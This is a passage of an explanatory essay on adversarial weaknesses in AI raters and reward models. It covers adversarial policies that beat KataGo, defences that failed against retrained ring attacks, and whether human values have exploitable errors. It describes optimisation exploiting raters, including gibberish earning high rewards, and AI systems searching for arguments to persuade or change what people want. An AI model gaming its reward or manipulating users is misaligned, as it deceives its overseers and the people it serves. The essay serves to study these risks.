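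Davis's essay had mentioned, as an encouraging sign, that image generators draw human faces without leaving out the nostrils. Another reader answered that nobody would expect strange errors from a model that produces more examples of what it was trained on, and that the danger comes from asking for something extreme. For example, asking for a plan as good as the best one in ten million amounts to searching over ten million plans. Davis replied that image generators handle requests for very unlikely pictures well in practice, but agreed that this does not remove the danger from much more capable AI.

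The same reader pointed out that developers want some surprising solutions. The system searching for plans may be unable to distinguish a clever new plan from one that exploits an error in the rater. A rater that gave low scores to everything unfamiliar would be safer, but it would also reject the new ideas the search is meant to find.

### Whether training has an adversary

A more fundamental objection is that computer security is the wrong model for alignment. One optimistic researcher argued in 2023 that a security measure blocking 99% of attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. But gradient descent doesn't look for ways around the developers' training method, so a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution.

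The researcher added that good values do not require perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Most people try to avoid such situations, and an AI that knew its weaknesses and wanted to keep its values could likewise avoid inputs that might corrupt them. A hostile AI would be a real adversary, but on this view an earlier failure would have produced it.

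An adversary doesn't have to be intelligent. Gradient descent adapts to the rater, though not to the developers' plans. Each training step moves the main model towards answers that the rater scores higher, including answers that don't deserve their scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also argues that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process. Such a process produced the gibberish that received high rewards.

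The two sides are partly describing different systems. A person can use their own judgement to avoid tempting situations, but a reward model can't select which answers it scores, because the main model's training determines them. The optimistic argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that already has good values and can protect them than for the helper models that are supposed to instil those values.

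### Whether superhuman skill brings robustness

Raters might stop having serious odd regions once they become good enough. This can be tested in the board game Go, where the best programs are far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program also searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

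Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo by playing many games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

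When the researchers changed the program to prevent this, they found another weakness. A new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, apparently because KataGo did not detect the danger. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 72% of games against an unpatched version that searched ten million visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. The adversary lost to amateurs, so it was exploiting a particular error rather than playing well. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat several top programs.

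Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-made examples of the ring to its training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary found new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. For the third, in case KataGo's convolutional network was to blame, the researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer instead. The table shows how often attacks won. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

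| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| More hand-made examples, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
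| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was designed for. The original adversary never beat the program trained on hand-made examples, but retraining the adversary raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computing that the defence had taken. Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring. People find the differences between these versions subtle and the new ones no harder to stop, but what the programs had learned about one version didn't reliably help them against the next.

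The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the newly trained adversary mostly failed once the program used 4,096 search visits per move. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might work. They suspect self-play is part of the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn how rings work. KataGo and the vision transformer both learned through self-play, so other training methods could do better.

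Later work has not removed the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs, and tests it against the ring adversary, among other tests. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of this kind that handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable. In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained an opponent against each of four strong programs, and in every case the opponent ended up winning about 100% of the time. This is weaker evidence about superhuman programs, because the best of the four won only two of five games against an advanced human player.

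Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and training already involves an opponent trying to win. The results are therefore good evidence that skill alone doesn't bring robustness. They are weaker evidence about reward models, which don't learn by self-play. But reward models usually learn from people's preferences, including mistaken ones, whereas a Go program learns from the actual result of each game.

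### If human values have odd regions

Human judgement is the standard in nearly all of these schemes, but it may have similar errors. Some alignment researchers compare human values to a learned model, because people formed their values in a limited range of situations, just as a network learns from limited data. On this view, human judgement may be sound only in a small, hard-to-define region surrounded by bad judgements. The small effects of altered pictures on human vision are only indirect evidence, since they concern perception, not values. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the closer example of cults, whose members have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives.

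One reply is that people don't rely only on quick reactions. They can reason about a situation, notice when their reasoning conflicts with their feelings, and stop to think or ask someone else. Human reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those it evolved in, whereas a network can fail on a picture almost identical to one in its training data.

But feelings and reasoning can fail together, as when people argue themselves into what they already want to believe. Some wrong arguments may also be very persuasive. Human safeguards often work against other people, who can try only a few arguments, but may not work against a system that tries millions. Such a system could search for arguments that persuade a model of a person and then use the best one on the real person, much as researchers used a model of monkeys' neurons to design pictures for the monkeys.

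If human values do have such errors, a rater that agreed with people about everything would be unsafe to optimise against, because it would share their mistakes. Labels from people would not fully fix a helper either, because the reviewer in the plan example would approve some of the overrated plans. Even an AI that always did what its users wanted could cause harm if it, or someone using it, could change what those users wanted.

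The standard would then have to be more than a person's first reaction. Developers could give more weight to judgements that people make with plenty of time, good information and the chance to talk to others, and could restrict the use of AI to persuade them. They could also limit how hard a system searches, since in the plan example a search of 1,000 plans gave better results than a search of ten million. Researchers disagree more about how urgent such weaknesses are than about whether people have them. Some would first make sure that AI systems try to do what people want, and deal with the errors in human values later, perhaps with those systems' help.
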